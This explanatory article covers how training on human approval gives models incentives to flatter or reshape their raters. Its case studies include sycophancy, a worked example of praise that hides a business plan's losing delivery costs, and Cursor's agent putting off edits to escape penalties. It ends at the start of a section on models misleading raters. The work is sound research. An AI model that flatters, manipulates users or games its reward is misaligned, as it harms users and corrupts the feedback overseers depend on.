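# Why training on human approval creates incentives to shape the approver

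## What does training on human approval reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. People compare or rate the model's answers, and training makes answers like the favoured ones more likely. Developers use RLHF where nobody can write a formula for a good result but most people can recognise one, such as a clear summary or sound advice. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and the method has since become a standard part of building chatbots.

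Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats training on human approval as one part of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Developers also train the model to imitate good answers, and they run reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Checkable problems take up a growing share of the effort. But programs can't check tone, advice or much else that people want from chatbots, so the training signal there still comes from human approval, or from an AI model standing in for the human judge.

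Approval here means any human signal that developers train on, whether a choice between two answers, a rating, a thumbs-up, or continued use of the product. The evaluator is the person who gives it. An answer can win approval because it is good, because the evaluator missed its flaws, or because it changed what the evaluator believes or wants. The training procedure receives the same kind of number in all three cases.

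### From a comparison to a training signal

Suppose a woman who plans to leave her job and sell meal kits asks a chatbot to review her business plan. She will charge $40 a box. Ingredients and packaging cost $28, so her spreadsheet shows a profit of $12. But the spreadsheet leaves out delivery, which costs $15, so she will lose $3 on each box, or $3,000 if she sells 1,000 boxes in her first year.

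A developer training on approval starts with a model that can already follow instructions and samples two replies to her request. One reply points out the missing delivery cost and suggests charging 46 dollars or having customers collect. The other praises the concept and adds a well-organised page on branding and competitors, but never mentions delivery. Paid annotators then pick the reply they prefer. Some interfaces also let them grade how strong the preference is, but Lambert notes that early projects reduced these grades to a plain choice before training on them. The chosen reply only has to be preferred to the other one, and both can be wrong.

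From many such choices the developer fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts how much evaluators would approve of a reply. The usual form goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the request, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the two replies, and *r* is the score that the reward model gives. The left side is the probability that an evaluator prefers *y*₁. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Fitting the reward model means adjusting *r* to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)).

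Suppose 73 of 100 annotators prefer the praise because they have only a few minutes each and do not rebuild the spreadsheet. The best-fitting reward gap is then ln(73/27), almost exactly 1 point in favour of the praise, and it would be the same if they had chosen the praise for any other reason.

In the last stage the developer trains the policy, which is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser pursues this target:

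$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score. The second, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Developers include the penalty because a reward model only approximates human judgement, and optimising hard against it tends to give bad results. The best policy under this target multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales so that the total is 1.

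In the business plan example, suppose the starting model gives the honest reply 80% of the time and the praise 20%. Training with β = 2 raises the praise to about 29%, with β = 0.5 to 65%, and with β = 0.2 to 97%. The penalty slows this shift whatever earned the extra point. It gives some protection against strategies that the starting model almost never produces, but less against ordinary human manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that language models trained on internet text already seem to pick up manipulative ways of writing along with persuasive ones.

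In the standard set-up, each request and its reply form a complete episode. The requests come from a fixed collection, so a reply does not affect what the policy sees next, and training credits the reply only with its own score.

### Paid annotators and ordinary users

An annotator judges answers to other people's questions, usually under written guidelines, and has no money at stake in those answers. Data companies deliver the judgements in batches, typically over several weeks. The judgements are fixed by the time the policy trains. A reward model then scores the policy's new replies, and no person reads them, so a manipulative reply at that stage cannot change the annotators who supplied the data.

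The separation is not complete, because developers often repeat the cycle, collecting fresh comparisons on the latest version of the model. Meta collected 14 rounds for Llama 2. Lambert also raises the possibility that labelling many examples in a row shifts the labeller's preferences, although the mathematics treats every judgement as independent. Still, the model has little opportunity to influence someone who compares answers for a few hours under instructions.

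Users, by contrast, judge answers to their own requests, have something at stake, and come back. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains directly on its users' responses. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* exceeds 25%. They took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next training step. They call this approach unusual because most developers train on static datasets or use paid labellers.

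Many products fall in between. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. Trained annotators supplied the main reward by ranking replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict user behaviour. It used two of these predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would react with a thumbs-up, to help select training examples. The team found the user data noisy even after heavy filtering and kept it in a supporting role. OpenAI also combines several signals. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that one update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward.

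When a model is trained repeatedly on live traffic, each version can influence the feedback used to train the next, which doesn't happen with one-off annotation. The people who rate next month's version have spent this month talking to the current one, and their conversations also become material for the next round of training. Nie and colleagues found that training on prompts from the latest model's traffic, instead of prompts from earlier versions, raised their measure of engagement depth by 10.6%. Whether this feedback loop rewards a model for changing its users depends on how the training assigns credit, especially on its horizon, the number of future steps of reward that count when training reinforces an action.

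### Three ways to earn more approval

Suppose the user is the woman with the meal kits. She rates the chatbot's review of her plan, then makes four more requests about the business, and the chatbot responds in the same manner throughout. The baseline for comparison would be a vague reply that calls the idea interesting and tells her to check her numbers. All the figures below are invented.

| Reply | How it raises approval | Chance of a thumbs-up now | Chance on each of four later requests | Expected thumbs-ups in total |
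|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague encouragement | (baseline) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| Finds the missing delivery cost | Serves her better | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Polished praise, silent on delivery | Exploits an error in her judgement | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| Praise, plus the lesson that founders who fret over costs never launch | Changes her | 0.70 | 0.90 | 4.3 |

The honest review scores higher than the baseline. RLHF relies on this effect, since doing the job better usually does please people more. The honest review is also the only reply in the table that saves her the 3,000 dollars, but it never gets the highest score. The polished praise scores highest if training counts one reply at a time, and the reply that taught her to stop asking about costs scores highest if training counts all five.

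The polished praise exploits weaknesses the woman already has. She cannot spot a missing line in a spreadsheet, and she takes length and good formatting as signs of care. The praise doesn't change her standards, so she would lower her rating at once if an accountant pointed out the omission in the margin. Sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering a user's view because it is theirs even when it is wrong, mostly works the same way, since it exploits people's existing liking for agreement.

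The lesson about timid founders lowers her approval of the chatbot a little at first, because it reads as a lecture, but raises it later because her standards have changed. By then her approval is sincere, and the accountant's note may no longer help, since she has learned to see such notes as a lack of nerve. A reply could get a similar result by changing her mood or what she sees, for instance by offering a tidied spreadsheet without the cost sheet.

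Changing someone is not wrong in itself. The honest review also changes her, since she learns that delivery costs 15 dollars and may come to value blunt reviews. People often come to like things they would have rated badly beforehand. Approval can rise whether a change improves or corrupts someone, so telling the two apart requires some other standard.

In all three cases, a real person does approve more. This differs from a more familiar failure, in which the policy finds text that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. Version 12 of Meta's chatbot appears to have failed in this more familiar way. Nie and colleagues report that the reward model built on user traffic favoured version 12's replies in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, yet engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Testing on real users caught this problem, but it would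 not catch polished praise, because users do like it.

Honesty would have earned the higher total over the five requests in the table if the woman had launched within days and come back with her first losses, because her later ratings of both flattering replies would have dropped sharply. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make a version of this argument for Cursor's coding agent in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They argue that people trying to get things done are less forgiving than a benchmark, so a reward that captures what they want leads to a better model. This is fairly convincing for code, since a program that fails tends to fail soon and in front of the person who asked for it. It is weaker for a business plan, a medical worry or a quarrel with a sister, where the consequences come late and may not be traceable to the advice.

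### Incentives without intentions

The claim that such training creates an incentive is a claim about the objective. Carroll and colleagues informally say that an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour increases the reward the system receives during training. More narrowly, an influence incentive exists when the best-scoring policies under an objective change the evaluator, compared with what would have happened without the system. The five-request version of the meal-kit example would have an influence incentive even if nobody had ever trained a model on it.

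Training can follow an incentive without any scheming by the model. A policy produces varied replies, and some happen to include the line about timid founders. Those replies receive more reward, so the update makes similar ones more frequent. The model doesn't need to represent the woman's mind or want to change it.

Cursor's coding agent is a real but harmless case that involves no change to the user. Its reward depended partly on the edits it made to people's code. Over training, the agent increasingly put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the edit rate was falling and changed the reward. They write that the model recognised it would escape punishment. They may be right, but the reward rule would have pushed its behaviour the same way even if the model had not recognised this.

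Carroll and colleagues reserve the word "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves some objective, and they add that using the word does not absolve designers of responsibility. They also note that a system may not pursue an incentive, because training may be too short, the data too limited or the model too weak, or because the optimiser may find another strategy that scores well enough. The size of the incentive also depends on how much the system can influence people. A system that can barely influence anyone gains little by trying, and a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step.

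A model may also manipulate people without being rewarded for it, because it imitates manipulative text. A transcript of a chatbot flattering someone is therefore weak evidence of what its training rewarded. Better evidence comes from changing only the reward and seeing whether the behaviour changes too.

### Where the worry came from

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument about social media in *Human Compatible* (2019), before chatbots were trained on approval. He argued that a recommender that maximises clicks can do better by changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict than by just showing them what they like. He suggested that users with more extreme political views are more predictable. The algorithm, he wrote, learns to modify its environment, "in this case the user's mind", to maximise its reward. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation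 in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) gives that line as the origin of its own work.

This claim about incentives holds up, provided the system can influence its users and training counts their later clicks. It was harder to show that existing recommenders had behaved this way. Extreme videos may draw clicks immediately, so a system trained only on immediate clicks might also show them, and the feed alone would not reveal which explanation was right. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that developers who choose to optimise a system over a long horizon give it a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. They argued that designers should estimate those shifts before deployment.

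As chatbots spread, researchers also began to warn about RLHF in particular. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) traced the method's mathematics to control theory, where the target stays fixed, as a thermostat's setting does while the room heats up. Human preferences change with experience, and the three researchers expected complicated feedback once companies began tuning popular models on their users' reactions. In the same year, Carroll, Chan and their co-authors listed approval, along with clicks and watch time, among the signals that a system could game by manipulating people.

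Russell's argument applies only partly to standard RLHF. His recommender interacts with the same person for months and is rewarded for each click. A policy in standard RLHF writes one reply, gets one score from a frozen reward model, and moves on to an unrelated request. It can gain reward by exploiting annotators' existing errors, but not by changing a person so that they approve of its later replies. The closest match to his case is a chatbot that developers keep retraining on the reactions of returning users.

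## Does training on ratings make models more sycophantic?

Sycophancy is the best-studied way for a model to exploit errors that its raters already make. If raters favour answers that agree with the person asking, training should make a model agree more often, even with people who are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens. Other groups that year tested open models at each stage of training and found that much of the sycophancy predated preference training.

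### From a small bias to a large change

Suppose someone asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can. It can't, so a good reply corrects them. Shapira and colleagues measure sycophancy as the average probability that a model endorses the user's view across requests like this one, where that view is false.

Recall that the best policy under RLHF multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), and write *s* for 1/β, the optimisation strength. Let *g* be any feature of a reply, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. Training then changes the average of *g* by

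$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(g,\,e^{s r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{s r}\big]}$$

After training, the average of *g* equals E[*g* e^(*sr*)] / E[e^(*sr*)], where both averages are over the starting model's replies. Subtracting E[*g*], the average before training, gives Cov(*g*, e^(*sr*)) / E[e^(*sr*)]. The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights e^(*sr*) than the others.

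Because *g* is either 0 or 1 here, the result reduces to a comparison of two groups. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree with the user, *m*₁ the average weight of the agreeing replies, and *m*₀ the average weight of the correcting ones:

$$p_{\text{after}}-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

Put another way, training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀.

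Suppose the starting model agrees with the muscle myth 30% of the time, and raters who compare an agreeing reply with a correction prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that preference into a reward gap of ln(62/38), or about 0.5. For simplicity, assume every agreeing reply earns a reward of 0.5 and every correction earns 0. At strength 2, each agreeing reply has a weight of e¹, about 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. This raises the odds of agreement from 3:7, or 0.43, to 1.16, which is a rate of about 54%. The raters' fairly mild preference is therefore enough to make the model endorse the myth more often than it corrects it. The same preference would produce 41% agreement at strength 1 and 84% at strength 5.

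Training barely shifts a model that almost always gives the same answer, because the shift depends on the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is how often the model agrees with the user. This factor is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30% of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1% of the time. With the same raters and the same optimisation, the second model would go from agreeing 1% of the time to 2.7%. Training under this target reweights replies that the model already gives, and a model that nearly always corrects the user has few agreeing replies to reweight.

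### Which rater preferences produce the gap

When optimisation is weak, the change in agreement is approximately *s* × *p*(1 − *p*) × the mean reward gap, which is the average reward of agreeing replies minus the average reward of corrections. In this case, the sign of the gap determines whether agreement rises or falls. In the muscle example, the formula gives a rise of 21 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 24.

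Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction can open such a gap. Shapira and colleagues summarise these comparisons in a "mixed-pair bias":

$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here *y*₁ is an agreeing reply, *y*₀ is a correction, and *P* is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. With unlimited data, and if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, *B* equals the mean reward gap. The bias is about agreeing with whoever is asking, so it can be positive for people on both sides of a political question. A dataset that represents both sides equally can therefore still teach a model to agree with everyone.

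Agreeing replies can win most comparisons and still have a negative *B*, because *B* averages log-odds and a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, yet *B* is about −0.09, so very weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. At strength 2, however, the fawning replies almost disappear, the mildly agreeing ones become more common, and total agreement rises from 30% to 46%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of the effect can change with optimisation strength, using the opposite case, in which a few excellent corrections cause strong optimisation to reduce agreement.

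Real preferences may not fit the formula, but the direction still holds if the bias exceeds the reward model's average error on mixed pairs times a factor that grows as preferences become more lopsided. That factor is about 11 if all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%. A bias of 0.5 would then be large enough to guarantee the direction if the average error were two percentage points, but not if it were five.

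Raters might prefer replies that agree with the user because agreeing seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also hold the same misconception and pick the reply that looks right to them. A shared misconception should matter most when the person who wrote the request also rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues call these ratings "author-coupled" and conjecture that they produce more sycophantic models than ratings from independent people. If they are right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings of their own chats is riskier than training on paid annotators' ratings of replies to other people's requests, even before any user has changed.

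### What reward models favour

Shapira and colleagues measured how often real reward models have this bias. They took factual questions from public datasets and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies by instructing the model to support the user and 64 by instructing it to be accurate. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

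Agreeing replies had a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Correcting replies therefore had the higher average reward on most prompts, and the theory implies that training with these reward models would reduce sycophancy there. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the number of prompts on each side, the size of the reward gaps, and how uncertain the starting model is.

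The 30 to 40% figure may partly reflect style. An instruction to support the user also tends to produce warmer and more confident prose, which reward models may score higher regardless of content. The researchers did not control for length or tone.

They then tested the predicted direction using best-of-*N* selection, which samples *N* replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. This doesn't change the model, but a larger *N* has much the same effect as a larger *s*. As *N* grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the rest. The test isn't fully independent, since the same reward model both sorted the prompts and picked the replies. But the sorting used replies from one model under special instructions, while the selection used another model's ordinary replies, so the reward model's preferences did carry over from one set of replies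 to the other. Across all the prompts, the second model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that would cancel the increase, but have not tried it in training.

### Earlier evidence from models and raters

Researchers suspected that training on ratings made models more sycophantic long before anyone had a theory of the effect, and the early evidence was mixed. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) gave models short biographies of invented users that revealed the users' views on politics, philosophy or language-technology research. Each biography ended with a two-option question on the same subject. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on the questions about philosophy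 and language-technology research. But large models did this after pretraining alone, which had only taught them to predict text, and RLHF neither increased the tendency nor removed it.

Later tests of pretrained models gave conflicting results. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers found sycophancy in large pretrained PaLM models, while a blogger who reran one of the 2022 tests on OpenAI's pretrained models found little or none.

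The evidence people now usually cite against ratings comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four writing tasks. In human comparisons collected by Anthropic, they found that raters were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, with truthfulness and other qualities held equal. They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on common misconceptions, and it scored a well-written sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure is due in large part to how little the bare correction offered, since the model usually scored a correction with a helpful explanation above the sycophantic reply. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the sycophantic reply still scored above the explained correction 45% of the time.

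A larger audit of human ratings found a weaker preference for validating replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far replies in three datasets of human ratings validated the user's claims. In all three, the most common result was a tie between the two replies' scores. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred reply was the more validating one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%. The figures were 28.4% and 19.8% in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. They were 15.8% and 14.3% in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries.

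Excluding ties, raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena chose the more validating reply about 59% of the time, close to the 62% in the muscle example. At 59%, the model in that example would go from 30% agreement to about 47%. This comparison overstates the support for the theory, because the audit pooled all claims, and the preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right and agreeing was a good answer. Such cases could still cause trouble if a model learns from them that agreement is rewarded in general, a risk that Bhattacharjee and colleagues also raise.

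When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured validation by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but disfavoured it by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters normally judge answers to their own questions, so the large gap there fits the author-coupling conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the replies, and none was designed to test the conjecture.

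### Open models at each stage of training

Biased ratings can have little effect on a finished model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect directly on three models whose developers had released checkpoints, or saved copies, from each stage of training. The models were SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 all went through pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and then preference training on pairs of better and worse replies. For preference training, OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. SmolLM3's developers used a close variant. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning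 on problems with checkable answers.

Yang and colleagues ran three kinds of test on every checkpoint. SycEval, which Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues published in 2025, challenges a model's correct answers in mathematics and medicine with increasingly forceful rebuttals and counts how often the model switches to a wrong answer. The tests with the 2022 biographies measure how often the model sides with the user's opinion, where 50% is neutral.

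The third test, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), measures social sycophancy, its term for excessive protection of a user's self-image. It doesn't need questions with correct answers. Its material includes 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, 3,777 statements that rest on questionable assumptions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In all 2,000 posts, the forum had decided that the poster did. An AI judge checks whether each reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing. A separate part presents a quarrel from both sides and checks whether the model tells each narrator that they were not at fault.

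The scores below are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

| Test | Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (drops a correct answer) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Biographies (sides with the user) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
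| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT (protects self-image) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of 0.3 points. SFT raised the ELEPHANT score much more, by 27 to 35 points. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3's score on the biographies, and it came after preference training, during the stage that rewards checkable answers.

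Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates answers siding with the user from answers that don't, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. Each model's four highest-scoring datasets were all for SFT. The researchers conclude that the developers who choose the SFT data may bear more responsibility than the people whose preferences usually get the blame.

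The volume comparison is the weaker part of their case. DPO learns from the difference between the chosen and the rejected reply, so the average content of the pairs is a poor guide to how DPO changes a model. In all three models, the chosen replies activated the sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did. The stage-by-stage scores count strongly against the idea that preference training created most of the sycophancy in these models.

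*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes where the preference pairs for two of the three models came from. In 125,000 of OLMo 3's pairs, the preferred reply was simply the one from a large model, and the rejected reply came from a much smaller one. GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000. Tülu 3's pairs also came from a GPT judge. Human raters did not choose between the replies for either model, so we cannot learn from these models what effect a human lean towards agreement would have had.

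### Why the studies disagree about the same models

Blank and colleagues found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3. They asked factual multiple-choice questions that all the tested models could answer, then pushed back with one of 11 short challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure. OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly at the same stage. Yang and colleagues had measured a rise of only 3.3 points on SycEval at OLMo 3's DPO stage. However, their rebuttals included arguments and citations, and the SFT model already gave in to those 60.5% of the time.

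The rise in OLMo 3 doesn't seem to come from the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe. Blank and colleagues had an AI judge score agreement in all of the preference pairs and found almost none of the expected bias. About 6% of both the chosen and the rejected replies agreed with a stance in the prompt. When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so if anything, the data discouraged agreement with false claims.

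The sycophancy came instead from the models that wrote the replies. The large model that wrote many of the chosen replies gave in under pressure 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. DPO passed this difference on to the trained model even though few of the pairs contained any pushback. When the team swapped the labels so that the small model's replies were the chosen ones, the trained model gave in only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% under the original labels. Across 15 pairs of writer models, the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

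This is a different route from approval to sycophancy, and it could operate with human raters too. Larger and more capable models tended to give in more in these tests. A rater who picks the better-written answer will often pick the more capable model's answer, and training on that choice may pass on some of that model's habits. This could happen even if the rater doesn't prefer agreement and the chosen answer isn't more agreeable.

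Two studies from October 2026 followed more models and reached different conclusions about where giving way begins. Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on multiple-choice questions. They distinguished deference, in which a claim in the prompt changes the model's answer, from capitulation, in which the model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. Other studies often combine the two.

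Every pretrained model showed deference. A professor's claim swayed these models more than an unreliable stranger's, and further training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. Capitulation was largely absent from the pretrained models that the team could measure. When a user only expressed doubt, released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Capitulation had already appeared by the SFT stage. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the OLMo series.

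Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only when the effect of a suggestion is larger than the lead its own answer had. Training after pretraining multiplied that lead by roughly 2 to 20. A released model can therefore change its answer less often than its pretrained version while giving the user's claim just as much weight. The larger lead makes the model less likely to abandon its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

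Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different result on capitulation. They tested 741 checkpoints from 30 model lineages, mostly on short moral scenarios. They wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then added a user's objection or a neutral remark. In most lineages, models gave way to objections before supervised fine-tuning or preference training began. OLMo 3 changed abruptly when instruction examples were added in the later part of its pretraining. Within 2,000 training steps, the gap between how often an opposing opinion and a neutral remark overturned the verdict rose from 24 to 59 percentage points. Later stages raised the average in some lineages and lowered it in others, with a median absolute change of 11 points.

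Both groups' results could be right, because a model might readily drop a moral verdict that someone else wrote for it but still defend a factual answer that it worked out itself. Huang and Cai also used plain labels for the two speakers, which pretrained models can follow, whereas Yao and colleagues ran the conversational test in each model family's chat format. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that pretrained models generally give way to misleading hints much less than their later versions do, and the same explanation may partly account for this. The paper attributes the difference to "alignment tuning", a term that does not separate training by imitation from training on ratings.

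Huang and Cai found a clearer role for preference training when they looked at individual questions. They recorded how much each model gave way on each of 240 scenarios. In models that went through SFT, the pattern across scenarios formed mainly during SFT and preference training. For the six models they compared most closely, they predicted which scenarios the finished model would give way on, after accounting for its behaviour without pressure. Adding data from the pretrained version barely improved the prediction, while adding data from the model's own DPO checkpoint removed between 85 and 98% of the remaining error.

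In one scenario, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. The chance that a model called Hermes 3 would reverse its verdict was 12% without an opposing opinion and 94% with one. For Meta's own chat model, built from the same pretrained model, the chance rose only from 49% to 60%.

### Squaring the theory with the measurements

The finding that most sycophancy exists before preference training is consistent with the theory. Shapira and colleagues describe how a reward changes a model from its starting point, which in practice is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. Their result doesn't require that model to be free of sycophancy. If the starting model always corrected its users, the reward would have no sycophancy to amplify.

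Percentage points can also understate a change when the starting score is high. Tülu 3's rise from 84.8% to 92.0% on the biographies doubles the odds that it sides with the user, and the same doubling would take a model from 30% to 47%. This conversion is rough because each score averages over many questions, and it doesn't explain the five comparisons in which preference training left sycophancy unchanged or reduced it.

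Shapira and colleagues found that the reward favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others, which could explain the mixed results. Training on such a reward would make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, with little change on average. Huang and Cai's data fit this account, since preference training strongly affected which questions a model gave in on but had no consistent effect on how often it gave in. This evidence is only suggestive, because neither group measured both the reward gap and the change in behaviour on the same questions and the same model.

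SFT may also pass on the effects of earlier ratings. Yang and colleagues point out that frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the SFT data for the models they studied. A small open model could therefore learn sycophancy by imitating a larger one that had learned it from raters. The researchers could not trace this because frontier developers don't publish how they train their models. In a preliminary check, the researchers found less sycophancy in a Stanford dataset of human preferences than in the models' own SFT and preference data.

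Experiments that change only the reward give more direct evidence about cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using an AI judge, and varied the judge's instructions. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness or social harmony, one set of instructions rewarded the value and the other rewarded its opposite. After 1,000 steps, models rewarded for the value wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite. The difference was positive for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10.

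The team had deliberately selected values that were likely to favour agreement, and 20 random values produced differences in both directions. So the experiment shows that a reward that favours agreement can make a model more sycophantic, but not that ordinary rewards favour agreement. The effect was also small. Placing a description of the user before the question, with no further training, increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 finished models.

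The evidence so far indicates that training on ratings tends to make a model more sycophantic when the ratings favour agreement, as human ratings sometimes do. In the best-documented open models, preference training has had no consistent effect on the average level of sycophancy. But those models are small, learned mostly from AI judgements, and were evaluated with standard tests, which can miss a shift in what a model endorses. Little of this research covers large models trained on the reactions of the people they talk to, which is the case closest to the original worry.

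A more decisive experiment would train copies of one model from the same SFT checkpoint on different ratings of the same replies. One copy would train on ratings from the people who wrote the requests, and another on ratings from independent raters. Researchers could measure the reward gap on every false-belief prompt before training, then check afterward whether agreement rose on the prompts where the gap was positive. Comparing the copies would also test the author-coupling conjecture.

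## Do models learn to mislead the people who rate them?

Agreeing with a rater's mistake wins approval only if the rater already holds a view. Raters often don't, and judge whether an answer is right from a quick look. A model could get better at passing that check without getting better at the task. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) and found that it happened, although a later reanalysis put part of their result in doubt.

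### Approval rose and accuracy did not

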